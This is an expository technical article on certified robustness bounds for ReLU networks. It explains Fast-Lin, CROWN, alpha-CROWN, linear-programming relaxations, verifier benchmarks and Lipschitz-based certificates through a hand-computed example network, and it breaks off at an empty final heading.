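# Certified robustness bounds for ReLU networks and fast computation of Jacobian bounds

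## The robustness radius and what a certified lower bound guarantees

A neural network that classifies images can change its decision when someone alters an image too slightly for a viewer to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the systematic study of such inputs to two independent groups. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks at test time, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Many defences followed, but stronger attacks broke a good number of them, so withstanding current attacks is weak evidence of safety. A certified robustness bound is a proof that, for one trained network and one input, no change smaller than a stated size can alter the decision.

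Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. We therefore cannot prove that a classifier is correct in general. We can, however, state mathematically that its decision stays the same nearby, once "decision" and "nearby" have exact meanings.

### A ReLU network and its margin

A feed-forward network passes its input, a list of numbers x, through a series of layers. Each layer applies an affine function: it multiplies its inputs by constants and adds constants. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each result separately. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by 0. An n-layer network has n weight matrices W1, …, Wn, n lists of added constants c1,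 …, cn, and n − 1 hidden layers:

- z1 = W1 x + c1 and h1 = ReLU(z1)
- z2 = W2 h1 + c2 and h2 = ReLU(z2), and so on through the hidden layers
- f(x) = Wn h(n−1) + cn

Each entry of z1, z2 and so on is one neuron's pre-activation, its value before the ReLU. The output f(x) holds one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

The predicted class depends only on differences between scores. For an input x0 and one rival class, the margin g(x) is the score of the class predicted at x0 minus the score of the rival. The predicted class outscores that rival wherever g is positive. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) states that the network is robust on a region exactly when the smallest margin, over all rivals and all points in the region, is positive. One can therefore treat the rivals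 one at a time and keep the worst result.

The margin is a ReLU network with a single output, whose last-layer weights are the predicted class's row of Wn minus the rival's row. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, recommend bounding this difference directly. Bounding the two scores separately can give a needlessly loose bound, because the lowest score of the predicted class and the highest score of the rival may occur at different inputs.

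A network small enough to compute by hand will serve as the test case for every method in the sections that follow. Its input is one number x, the input to certify is x0 = 0, and its layers are:

- a1 = ReLU(x + 2) and a2 = ReLU(−0.5x + 2)
- b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) and b2 = ReLU(a1 + a2 − 4)
- g = b1 + b2 − 3.5

The network has three layers, two of them hidden. At x = 0, a1 and a2 are both 2, so b1 is 4, b2 is 0 and the margin is 0.5. At x = −1, a1 is 1 and a2 is 2.5, so b1 is 3.5, b2 is 0 and the margin is 0.

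### Norms, balls and three distances

How "nearby" two inputs are depends on the norm used to measure the change between them, and three norms are common. The l1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the inputs, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any one input. If one pixel changes by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the size of the change is 0.7 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 0.4 in l-infinity.

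The ball of radius ε around x0 is the set of all inputs at distance ε or less from x0. For a network with two inputs, the l2 ball is a disc, the l-infinity ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes, and the l1 ball is a square standing on one corner. For an image, an l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.1, while an l1 ball of the same radius limits the total change across all pixels to 0.1. Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable. For one small classifier of handwritten digits, Weng and colleagues used the same method to certify average radii of 0.031 in l-infinity, 0.63 in l2 and 3.9 in l1. With a single input, as in the worked example, the three norms coincide and the distance is the absolute value of x.

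The exact radius r0 is the distance, in the chosen norm, from x0 to the nearest point where the margin reaches zero. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion. The margin is continuous and cannot become negative without passing through zero, so it is positive throughout every ball around x0 with radius less than r0.

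In the worked example, the margin near 0 equals 0.5 + x for positive x and 0.5 + 0.5x for negative x. To the right of 0 the margin never decreases, so it stays positive. To the left it falls to zero at x = −1, so the exact radius is 1. Further left the margin is negative until x = −3, where it crosses zero and becomes positive again.

Finding r0 is NP-hard in general, and so researchers usually work with two other numbers that enclose it. In order of size:

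certified radius ≤ exact radius ≤ distance found by an attack

A certified radius, usually called a robustness certificate, is a proven lower bound on r0. It guarantees that every input within that distance receives the same decision, but does not show what happens just beyond it. Zero is always a valid certified radius but a useless one, so the aim is a bound close to r0 that can be computed in reasonable time. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) distinguishes three main sources of certificates: formal verification of a given network, randomised smoothing (a majority vote over noisy copies of the input), and networks designed to limit how fast their scores can change.

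An attack searches for an input near x0 with a different decision. If it finds one, the margin reaches zero somewhere on the straight line from x0 to that input, so r0 is at most the distance between them. In the worked example, an attack might find x = −1.5, where the margin is −0.25, so r0 is at most 1.5. A failed attack does not prove anything about r0, since a better search might have succeeded.

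Weng and colleagues measured all three distances on digit classifiers small enough for an exact solver, averaging over 100 test images in the l-infinity norm. For a two-layer network with 20 neurons per hidden layer, their best certified radius was 0.0309, the exact radius 0.0777 and the attack distance 0.0806. The attack distance was therefore about 4 percent above the exact radius, and the certified radius was about 40 percent of it. With one more layer, the figures were 0.0229, 0.0682 and 0.0811, so both bounds were proportionally further from the exact radius. They also tested CLEVER, a score that estimates the lower bound from gradients at sampled inputs. Its value on the two-layer network, 0.0428, was closer to the exact radius than the certified radius was, but sampling can miss the worst point in the ball, so the score is not a guaranteed lower bound.

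A certificate covers one input and the ball around it. A rotated image usually lies far outside a small ball around the original, and each new image needs its own certificate. A certificate also does not show that the network's decision is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network is wrong at x0, the certificate guarantees only that the network stays wrong throughout the ball.

### Why a ReLU network is affine in pieces

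The straight pieces in the worked example come from the ReLU. An activation pattern is the list of which ReLU neurons are on, with a positive pre-activation, and which are off. Once the pattern is given, each ReLU amounts to multiplication by 1 or by 0. If D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, a three-layer network becomes

f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + c1) + c2) + c3

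and only multiplication by constants and addition of constants remain. The network is affine wherever the pattern stays the same.

The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show layer by layer that linear inequalities describe it. First-layer pre-activations are affine in x, so the requirement that a given neuron be on, or off, is a linear inequality. Where all of those hold, the second-layer pre-activations are affine in x too, and the same step applies again. For the worked example the regions are intervals:

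| Inputs | Neurons that are on | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| x below −4 | a2, b1, b2 | −3.5 − x |
| −4 to −2 | a2, b1 | −1.5 − 0.5x |
| −2 to 0 | a1, a2, b1 | 0.5 + 0.5x |
| 0 to 4 | a1, a2, b1, b2 | 0.5 + x |
| x above 4 | a1, b1, b2 | −3.5 + 2x |

Four neurons could produce 16 patterns, but only five occur. For larger networks, even counting the regions is intractable under standard assumptions, as Stargalla and colleagues proved for networks with a single hidden layer.

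*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) showed that a single linear region is sometimes enough to give the exact radius. Within the region around x0, the margin and every pre-activation are affine functions of the form w·x + c, and the distance from x0 to the zero set of such a function is |w·x0 + c| divided by the dual norm of w. (l1 and l-infinity are dual to each other, and l2 is its own dual.) The decision distance is this distance for the margin. The boundary distance is the smallest such distance among the hidden neurons, at which the activation pattern first changes. If the decision distance is no larger than the boundary distance, it is the exact radius. Otherwise, the boundary distance is still a certified radius, since the margin cannot reach zero before the pattern changes.

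Suppose the input to certify in the worked example were −0.75. The margin there is 0.125 and its slope is 0.5, so the decision distance is 0.25. The nearest change of pattern is at 0, a distance of 0.75, so the exact radius is 0.25. At −0.25, the decision distance is 0.75, but the pattern changes after 0.25, so the method certifies only 0.25. At x0 = 0, the pre-activation of b2 is zero, so the boundary distance is also zero and the method yields only the trivial bound. Real networks have a milder form of this problem. Croce and colleagues found the regions of normally trained networks too small for meaningful guarantees, and proposed a training method that enlarges them. With it, they could compute the exact radius for up to 99 percent of test points, depending on the dataset.

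### Always-on, always-off and uncertain neurons

A useful ball around an input of an ordinary network spans many regions. The methods that handle such balls begin by working out which neurons can switch inside them. For each neuron they compute pre-activation bounds, two numbers l and u that enclose its pre-activation for every input in the ball. There are then three cases:

- If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on, and its ReLU does nothing.
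- If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off, and its output is 0.
- If l is below 0 and u above 0, the neuron is uncertain: as far as the bounds show, it may be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call neurons stably active, stably inactive or unstable. Only the unstable neurons make the smallest margin hard to compute, because without them the network is affine on the whole ball and a formula gives the margin. Tjeng and colleagues cite the large fraction of neurons that provably never switch as one reason their exact verifier could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs.

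The bounds l and u must be valid but need not be tight. In the worked example, a1 ranges from 1 to 3 and a2 from 1.5 to 2.5 over the ball of radius 1. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 4 puts the pre-activation of b2 between −1.5 and 1.5. The actual range is −0.5 to 0.5, because a1 and a2 move in opposite directions as x changes and partly cancel. Loose bounds can make a neuron count as uncertain when it never switches, and they carry over into the bounds of later layers.

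In the example, a1 is always on in balls of radius up to 2, a2 in balls of radius up to 4, and b1 in every ball. The pre-activation of b2 equals 0.5x near 0, so it changes sign at 0, and b2 is uncertain in every ball around 0. Any method run on this network therefore has to handle an uncertain neuron.

### From a yes-or-no verifier to a radius

A verifier takes a network, an input and a ball around that input, and tries to prove that the network's decision is the same throughout the ball. It is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it also settles every query, given enough time. If the decision changes somewhere in the ball, a complete verifier produces an input where it differs.

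Fast methods are sound but incomplete. They replace the exact set of outputs that the network can produce on the ball with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If the margin is positive everywhere in the larger set, it is also positive everywhere in the exact set, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues for ReLU networks. If the larger set includes negative margins, the query is undecided, because the network may never produce those outputs. In the worked example, the smallest margin in the ball of radius 0.8 around 0 is 0.1, so the network is robust there. A method that could prove only that the margin is at least −0.1 would still have to return "unknown". Complete verifiers work with the exact set, but under a time limit they too leave some queries undecided, as Tjeng and colleagues note.

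Each query tests one ball size, so a program finds the radius by binary search over sizes. This works because balls around the same input are nested, so a proof for one ball covers every smaller ball, and a counterexample in one ball lies in every larger ball. Each query has to cover the whole ball, not just its edge. In the worked example, the margin is positive at −3.5 and 3.5, the two points at distance 3.5, but the ball also contains −1, where it is not positive.

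*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how to bound r0 with a complete verifier. The search starts with a known safe radius as the lower bound and a known unsafe radius as the upper bound, and tests a radius between them. If the verifier proves the tested radius safe, that radius becomes the new lower bound. If it finds a counterexample, the upper bound drops to the counterexample's distance from x0, which may be less than the tested radius. If the verifier runs out of time at that radius, both bounds stay the same and the search tries a different one. The search stops when the gap between the bounds is below a chosen precision or its time budget is spent, and both bounds are valid in either case.

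On the worked example, 0 can serve as the safe end and the attack distance of 1.5 as the unsafe one:

1. The first query, at 0.75, succeeds, and the lower end becomes 0.75.
2. The second, at 1.125, fails. If the counterexample is x = −1.1, the upper end becomes 1.1.
3. The third, at 0.925, succeeds.
4. The fourth, at 1.0125, fails again, say at x = −1.0125.

Four queries have placed the exact radius between 0.925 and 1.0125.

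Each of these queries can be slow on real networks. Elsaleh and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 handwritten digits, using the complete verifier Marabou and a fully connected network from the verification competition VNN-COMP. At a precision of 0.001, the search finished within the time limit for 160 digits, and for 185 when the verifier reused facts it had derived in earlier queries.

With an incomplete verifier, the same search gives only a lower bound on r0. When the verifier returns "unknown", the search moves to a smaller ball, but r0 could still be larger. The result is therefore the largest ball for which the verifier found a proof. Weng and colleagues compute their certified radii this way. Their method quickly computes a lower bound on the margin for each ball size, and the search looks for the largest size at which that bound is still positive.

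## Bounding the output with linear functions

The simplest way to bound the margin over a ball is to pass intervals through the network. The lower bound of an affine function uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The ReLU then turns an interval from l to u into one from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0). In the worked example, with a ball of size e around 0, a1 is at least 2 − e and a2 is at least 2 − 0.5e, so b1 is at least 4 − 1.5e. The lower bound for b2 is 0. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 1.5e, which certifies a radius of 1/3, while the exact radius is 1.

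Adding the intervals for a1 and a2 loses precision because the changes in a1 and a2 partly cancel, and their true sum is 4 + 0.5x. An interval gives each neuron's range but not whether the neuron increases or decreases with x. Linear methods instead bound each neuron by affine functions of the input, so the changes still partly cancel when we add the bounds.

### Two parallel lines for an uncertain neuron

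Weng and colleagues proposed two algorithms: Fast-Lin, which bounds the network's outputs, and Fast-Lip, which bounds its derivatives. Fast-Lin has nothing to approximate at a neuron that never switches. For an uncertain neuron with pre-activation t between l and u, it encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · t ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u/(u − l) · (t − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is convex, so it never rises above that line. The lower line is parallel to the upper one and passes through the origin. Its slope is between 0 and 1, which keeps it below both pieces of the graph. For example, if l is −1 and u is 3, the slope is 0.75 and the vertical distance between the lines is 0.75.

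In the worked example, b2 is the only uncertain neuron for balls of size up to 2. Its pre-activation ranges from −0.5e to 0.5e, so the slope is 0.5 whatever the size of the ball.

### Substituting backwards to the input

The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. To bound it from below, Fast-Lin replaces each uncertain output with its lower line if the output's weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. This is because increasing an output raises the margin when its weight is positive and lowers it when the weight is negative.

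This leaves an affine function of the last hidden layer's pre-activations, which are themselves affine in the previous layer's outputs. Fast-Lin substitutes that expression, multiplies out, and uses the signs of the combined coefficients to choose lines for the previous layer. These signs may differ from those of the network's own weights. Fast-Lin repeats the process until only x remains.

In matrix form, let w be the margin's row of last-layer weights and c its constant. For hidden layer k, let D(k) be the diagonal matrix with 1 for each neuron that is always on, 0 for each that is always off and u/(u − l) for each uncertain one. Then:

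- A(n−1) = w
- A(k−1) = A(k) D(k) Wk, for k from n − 1 down to 1
- g(x) ≥ A(0) x + C

The constant C includes c and the terms A(k) D(k) ck from every hidden layer. Each neuron that uses its upper line also lowers C by the absolute value of its coefficient times the gap between its two lines. Because the lines are parallel, an upper bound on the margin has the same row A(0) and differs only in C, so one pass gives both bounds.

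It remains to minimise an affine function over the ball, and this has a closed form. If the ball has radius e in the lp norm, the smallest value is

A(0) x0 + C − e · ‖A(0)‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and the lq norm is the dual norm introduced earlier. Suppose A(0) is the row (2, −1) and e is 0.1. In the l-infinity ball, the worst change moves both inputs by 0.1 and lowers the function by 0.3. In the l1 ball it spends the whole 0.1 on the first input and lowers the function by 0.2. In l2 the drop is about 0.22. No optimisation solver is necessary for any of them.

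The worked example takes four steps:

1. b1 is always on, so it equals a1 + a2. The weight of b2 is positive, so its lower line, 0.5(a1 + a2 − 4), replaces it.
2. Collecting terms gives g ≥ 1.5(a1 + a2) − 5.5.
3. Both first-layer neurons are on, so a1 + a2 is 4 + 0.5x, and g ≥ 0.5 + 0.75x.
4. Over the ball, the smallest value of this function is 0.5 − 0.75e.

The bound is positive for e below 2/3, twice the radius that interval bounds certify. The radius of 2/3 is still less than 1 because the lower line for b2 equals −0.25e at x = −e, although a ReLU's output is never negative. The upper line for b2 gives an upper bound of 0.5 + e on the margin, which is the exact maximum over the ball.

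### Pre-activation bounds, layer by layer

The lines depend on l and u, which Fast-Lin computes with the same procedure. First-layer pre-activations are affine in x, so the dual-norm formula gives their exact ranges, which determine the first layer's lines. Fast-Lin then treats each second-layer pre-activation as the output of a two-layer network and bounds it by substituting backwards. It repeats this for the remaining hidden layers. In the example at e = 1, this gives the pre-activation of b2 a range of −0.5 to 0.5, which is exact. The interval method gave −1.5 to 1.5.

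These numbers all change with the size of the ball, so the certified radius of a deep network has no simple formula. Fast-Lin finds it by binary search, recomputing every bound at each size. Weng and colleagues limited the search to 15 sizes per image.

One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). Bounding the hidden layers multiplies that time, since every neuron in them needs its own bounds and later layers need longer passes. Using intervals for the hidden layers and the linear method only for the output could save time, but it can also make the bounds much looser. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split networks across two graphics processors and used intervals at some hidden layers to limit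 communication. The shallowest of their three digit classifiers did not need the intervals, and its bounds did not change. The lower bound moved by up to 5.6 on the next classifier and by up to 792 on the deepest. All the bounds remained valid, but a bound that is off by hundreds is too loose to certify anything.

### Choosing the lower slope: CROWN and alpha-CROWN

Nothing requires the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. Any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. With such a line for b2, the worked example gives

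g ≥ 0.5 + 0.5(1 + a)x ≥ 0.5 − 0.5e(1 + a)

| Lower slope a | Lower bound on the margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 − 0.5e | 1 |
| 0.5 (Fast-Lin) | 0.5 − 0.75e | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0.5 − e | 1/2 |

With a = 0 the method reaches the exact radius, and with a = 1 it does worse than Fast-Lin.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) used this freedom in a method called CROWN, described in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. CROWN allows each neuron different upper and lower slopes, so Fast-Lin is a special case. It also covers activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Because the slopes can differ, the lower and upper bounds on the output no longer share one row A(0), and each needs its own coefficients.

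For each neuron in a ReLU network, CROWN sets the slope of the lower line to 0 if |l| ≥ u and to 1 otherwise (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*). This choice minimises the area between the upper and lower lines. With l = −1 and u = 3, that area is 2 for slope 1 and 6 for slope 0, while Fast-Lin's parallel lines enclose an area of 3. Zhang and colleagues report certified radii up to 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin's, with a comparable amount of computation. A network with over 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core.

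In the worked example l and u are equal in size, so the rule picks slope 0 and CROWN certifies the exact radius. This is partly luck, because the rule minimizes the area for each neuron separately, which does not always give the best bound on the margin. If the input to certify were 0.1, the exact radius would be 1.1, the distance to −1. The pre-activation of b2 would reach slightly further above zero than below it, so the rule would switch to slope 1 and CROWN would certify only 0.6. Fast-Lin's parallel lines would certify about 0.74, and slope 0 would still certify 1.1.

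Alpha-CROWN treats the lower slopes as adjustable parameters instead of guessing them. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) attributes the method to Xu and colleagues (2021) and describes three steps: compute pre-activation bounds, replace each ReLU with a line with a slope between 0 and 1, and substitute backwards. This gives a lower bound on the output that depends on the slopes, and gradient ascent then adjusts all the slopes together to raise the bound. In the worked example, the derivative of the bound with respect to a is −0.5e, so gradient ascent lowers a to 0. For the input 0.1, it does the same once the ball is large enough for b2 to be uncertain, and reaches 1.1.

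Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop the ascent at any point without risking a false certificate. The optimisation needs more passes and more memory. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin combined alpha-CROWN with branch and bound, they found that the stored slopes, rather than the network's weights, filled the processor's memory.

### The linear program behind the lines

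The tightest convex region around one ReLU's graph is a triangle. If h is the neuron's output, three inequalities describe it: h ≥ 0, h ≥ t and h ≤ u/(u − l) · (t − l). One can then minimize the margin subject to all three inequalities for every uncertain neuron. For an l-infinity or l1 ball, this is a linear program (a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints), which standard solvers handle. Fast-Lin and CROWN are faster because they fix a single lower line for each neuron in advance.

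Wong and Kolter, publishing in the same year as Fast-Lin, started from this linear program. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem whose feasible solutions each give a lower bound on the original minimum. Any feasible dual solution therefore certifies a lower bound, without the need to solve either problem. In the worked example, the dual gives weight 1 − a to the constraint b2 ≥ 0 and weight a to b2 ≥ 0.5x. The weighted sum is b2 ≥ 0.5ax, which is the lower line of slope a, and the dual value is 0.5 − 0.5e(1 + a), the same bound as before.

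Wong and Kolter set their dual variables with a formula. Weng and colleagues point out that this formula yields exactly Fast-Lin's procedure for the layer-wise bounds. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed and searched for the largest certified radius of a trained network, whereas Wong and Kolter wanted bounds to use during training.

If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, adjusting the slopes in alpha-CROWN amounts to searching for a better dual solution, and by duality the best one matches the optimum of the linear program. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes optimised slopes as competitive with linear programming in tightness and efficient to run on graphics processors.

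### Fast-Lin against linear programming on large networks

In 2018, Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with a commercial solver to see how much tightness is lost in practice by not solving the linear program. They ran the comparison on one processor core and averaged the results over 100 images, choosing a random rival class for each. The networks in the table classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

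| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin radius | Linear program radius | Fast-Lin time | Linear program time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | l-infinity | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | 0.156 s | 20.8 s |
| 2 layers | l2 | 0.633 | 0.752 | 0.128 s | 195 s |
| 2 layers | l1 | 3.88 | 4.47 | 0.139 s | 48.1 s |
| 3 layers | l-infinity | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | 1.12 s | 52.7 s |
| 3 layers | l2 | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.906 s | 714 s |
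| 3 layers | l1 | 2.60 | 2.92 | 0.863 s | 109 s |

Each hidden layer has 1,024 neurons. By Weng and colleagues' definition, the two-layer network has one hidden layer. However, they elsewhere count 4,096 hidden neurons in a four-layer network, and by that count each network would have one more hidden layer than the definition gives.

Fast-Lin's radii were 9 to 16 percent smaller than those from linear programming, but Fast-Lin was about 50 to 1,500 times faster. The comparison understates what linear programming can do, because the solver handled only the final output and took its hidden-layer bounds from Fast-Lin. Solving a linear program for every hidden neuron as well was feasible only on networks with 20 neurons per layer. On the three-layer network of that size, this raised the l2 radius from 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.47 for Fast-Lin. The l-infinity radius rose only from 0.0241 to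 0.0246.

With four layers of 1,024 neurons, the linear program was no longer practical. Fast-Lin took 2.25 seconds and certified an l-infinity radius of 0.0082, about one sixteenth of the distance at which an attack succeeded. For the two-layer network, the certified radius was about one quarter of that distance. The bound therefore loosens with depth, because each layer adds its own approximation.

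The radius also depends heavily on how the network was trained. When Weng and colleagues retrained the three-layer network on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.3, Fast-Lin's average radius rose from 0.022 to 0.173, while test accuracy fell from 98.5 to 97.3 percent.

### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Better slopes and better solvers can only bring a method closer to the optimum of the triangle relaxation, which may itself be far from the true bound. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) placed the existing methods based on linear programming in one framework and computed the best bound it allows, which took more than 22 years of processor time. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, trained normally or for robustness, this bound did little to close the gap between the bounds from fast verifiers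 and those from attacks. They called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

A gap between a certificate and an attack can come from a weak attack or a loose relaxation. The relaxation was loose on the small networks for which Weng and colleagues knew the exact radius. On the three-layer network with 20 neurons per layer, solving every linear program certified an l-infinity radius of 0.0246, while the exact radius was 0.0682.

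The barrier does not affect the worked example, because its one uncertain neuron has a positive weight and the triangle's lower edges coincide with the ReLU's graph. It can affect the bound when several uncertain neurons interact. Suppose two neurons both compute h = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, and let the margin be h1 − h2 + 0.2. The neurons always agree, so the margin is 0.2 everywhere. But each triangle separately allows any output between its edges. At x = 0 the triangles allow h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.5, so the margin appears to fall to −0.3. No choice of slopes can fix this, because the linear program does not require the two outputs to be equal.

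Multi-neuron relaxations bound the outputs of a small group of neurons jointly, which preserves dependencies between them. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues cite kPoly as an example and note that earlier approaches of this kind were tighter but slower and more complicated.

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every computation the network can perform but excludes some values the relaxation allows. In the two-neuron case, h1 ≥ h2 is such an inequality, and adding it restores the correct bound of 0.2. In a real network, it is hard to find useful cuts among the many possible ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists two cutting-plane methods in the winning verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN. GCP-CROWN brings general cutting planes into bound propagation. BICCOS finds cuts during branch and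 bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that it takes logical implications found during splitting and turns them into constraints that tighten the bounds for the whole problem.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that a relaxation can pass the barrier even while relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle depends only on the neuron's pre-activation, not on the separate inputs that make it up. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(v1 + v2 − 1) from two inputs between 0 and 1. Its pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper edge is (v1 + v2)/2. At v1 = 1 and v2 = 0, this allows an output of 0.5, although the real output is 0. The tightest convex region over both inputs has two upper bounds, v1 and v2, and v2 limits the output to 0 at that point.

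For a neuron with many inputs, the number of such inequalities can grow exponentially. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that a program can find the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs, so it can add them as needed. Their fast algorithm substitutes backwards, runs a forward pass to find which inequalities to add, and substitutes backwards again with the tighter bounds. It certified more images than an exact solution of the triangle relaxation. The barrier therefore limits methods that use only pre-activations, and other methods can exceed it with modest extra computation.

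### The size of networks within reach

Current tools run on graphics processors, handle convolutions and residual connections, and can bound much larger networks than those considered large in 2018. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, used auto_LiRPA, a library for this kind of bound propagation, on image classifiers with up to 17 million parameters. Fewer than ten runs exceeded the available memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, processing 2,048 inputs at once. The first weight matrix takes up about 4 gigabytes of memory, but the computation needed nearly 27 gigabytes on a single processor. Splitting the work between two processors halved that.

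The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel and some to all 150,528 input values. Size alone does not determine difficulty, since the same tool settled 80 percent of the queries on CIFAR-100 residual networks with only 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 88.5 percent on a similar network for TinyImageNet.

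These results also rely on branching and cutting planes. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, is a better measure of bound propagation alone. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then alpha-CROWN, and leaves the query unresolved if all three fail. It proved 544 properties across 17 benchmarks, while the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, proved 1,982 across 24. On malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 121. On the CIFAR-100 networks, SuperSimple proved none and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 127, but the organisers of that benchmark had already removed every image that plain CROWN could certify.

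## How a bound on the Jacobian gives a robustness radius

Fast-Lin and CROWN bound the value of the margin. Another family of methods bounds how fast the margin can change, then divides the margin at x0 by that bound to get a robustness radius. If the margin is 0.5 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero at any distance less than 0.5. The bound on the rate comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The margin is a single number, so its Jacobian has one row, the gradient.

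### The Lipschitz certificate

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. Weng and colleagues generalised the argument in their paper on CLEVER. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The region is the ball of radius R around x0, in a chosen norm.
2. L is a number such that |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in that ball.
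3. Therefore g is positive at every distance from x0 below min(R, g(x0)/L).

The conclusion follows because g(x) is at least g(x0) − L · ‖x − x0‖ inside the ball. If the input is one-dimensional, the graph of the margin lies between two lines of slope L and −L that cross at x0, so it cannot reach zero any closer to x0 than the lower line does.

The smallest valid L is the local Lipschitz constant of the margin on the ball. Any larger L is also valid but gives a smaller radius, so a proof needs an upper bound on the local constant.

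The cap at R is needed because L may not hold outside the ball. Consider a second margin, m(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − 9 · ReLU(x − 0.2), at the input 0. Its slope is 0 to the left of 0, −1 between 0 and 0.2, and −10 beyond 0.2. On the ball of radius R = 0.2, L = 1, so m(0)/L = 1. Without the cap, we would certify a radius of 1, although the margin reaches zero at x = 0.28. The cap reduces the certified radius to 0.2, within which the margin stays positive.

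We can choose any R, but the certified radius cannot exceed it. A larger ball may contain steeper slopes, which would raise L. In the worked example from the first section, L is 1 for R up to 4 and 2 for larger R, because the margin has slope 2 to the right of x = 4. The certified radius is therefore 0.3 for R = 0.3, 0.5 for any R from 0.5 to 4, and only 0.25 for R = 5.

Some methods give a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of class scores instead of for the margin. The quotient then needs a correction, because the predicted class's score can fall while the rival's rises. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that for the lp norm the quotient must also be divided by 2^(1 − 1/p), which is 1 in l1, about 1.41 in l2 and 2 in l-infinity. Bounding the margin directly avoids this correction.

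### L as the largest gradient

For a ReLU network, L has a simple form. The straight line between two inputs x and y in the ball passes through finitely many activation regions. Within each region the margin is affine with some gradient w, and a step v changes it by w·v. Hölder's inequality bounds the size of that change by ‖w‖q · ‖v‖p, with lq the dual norm as before. Adding up the steps gives

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ (largest ‖w‖q over the regions in the ball) · ‖x − y‖p

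The local Lipschitz constant is the largest dual norm of the gradient in the ball. No smaller constant is valid, because a short step in the worst direction, taken inside the region with the largest gradient, changes the margin by exactly that norm times the length of the step.

The argument requires the line segment between x and y to stay inside the region, which it always does in a ball. On a region made of two separate intervals, a function could have gradient 0 everywhere and still take different values on the two intervals.

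### Kinks and the Clarke Jacobian

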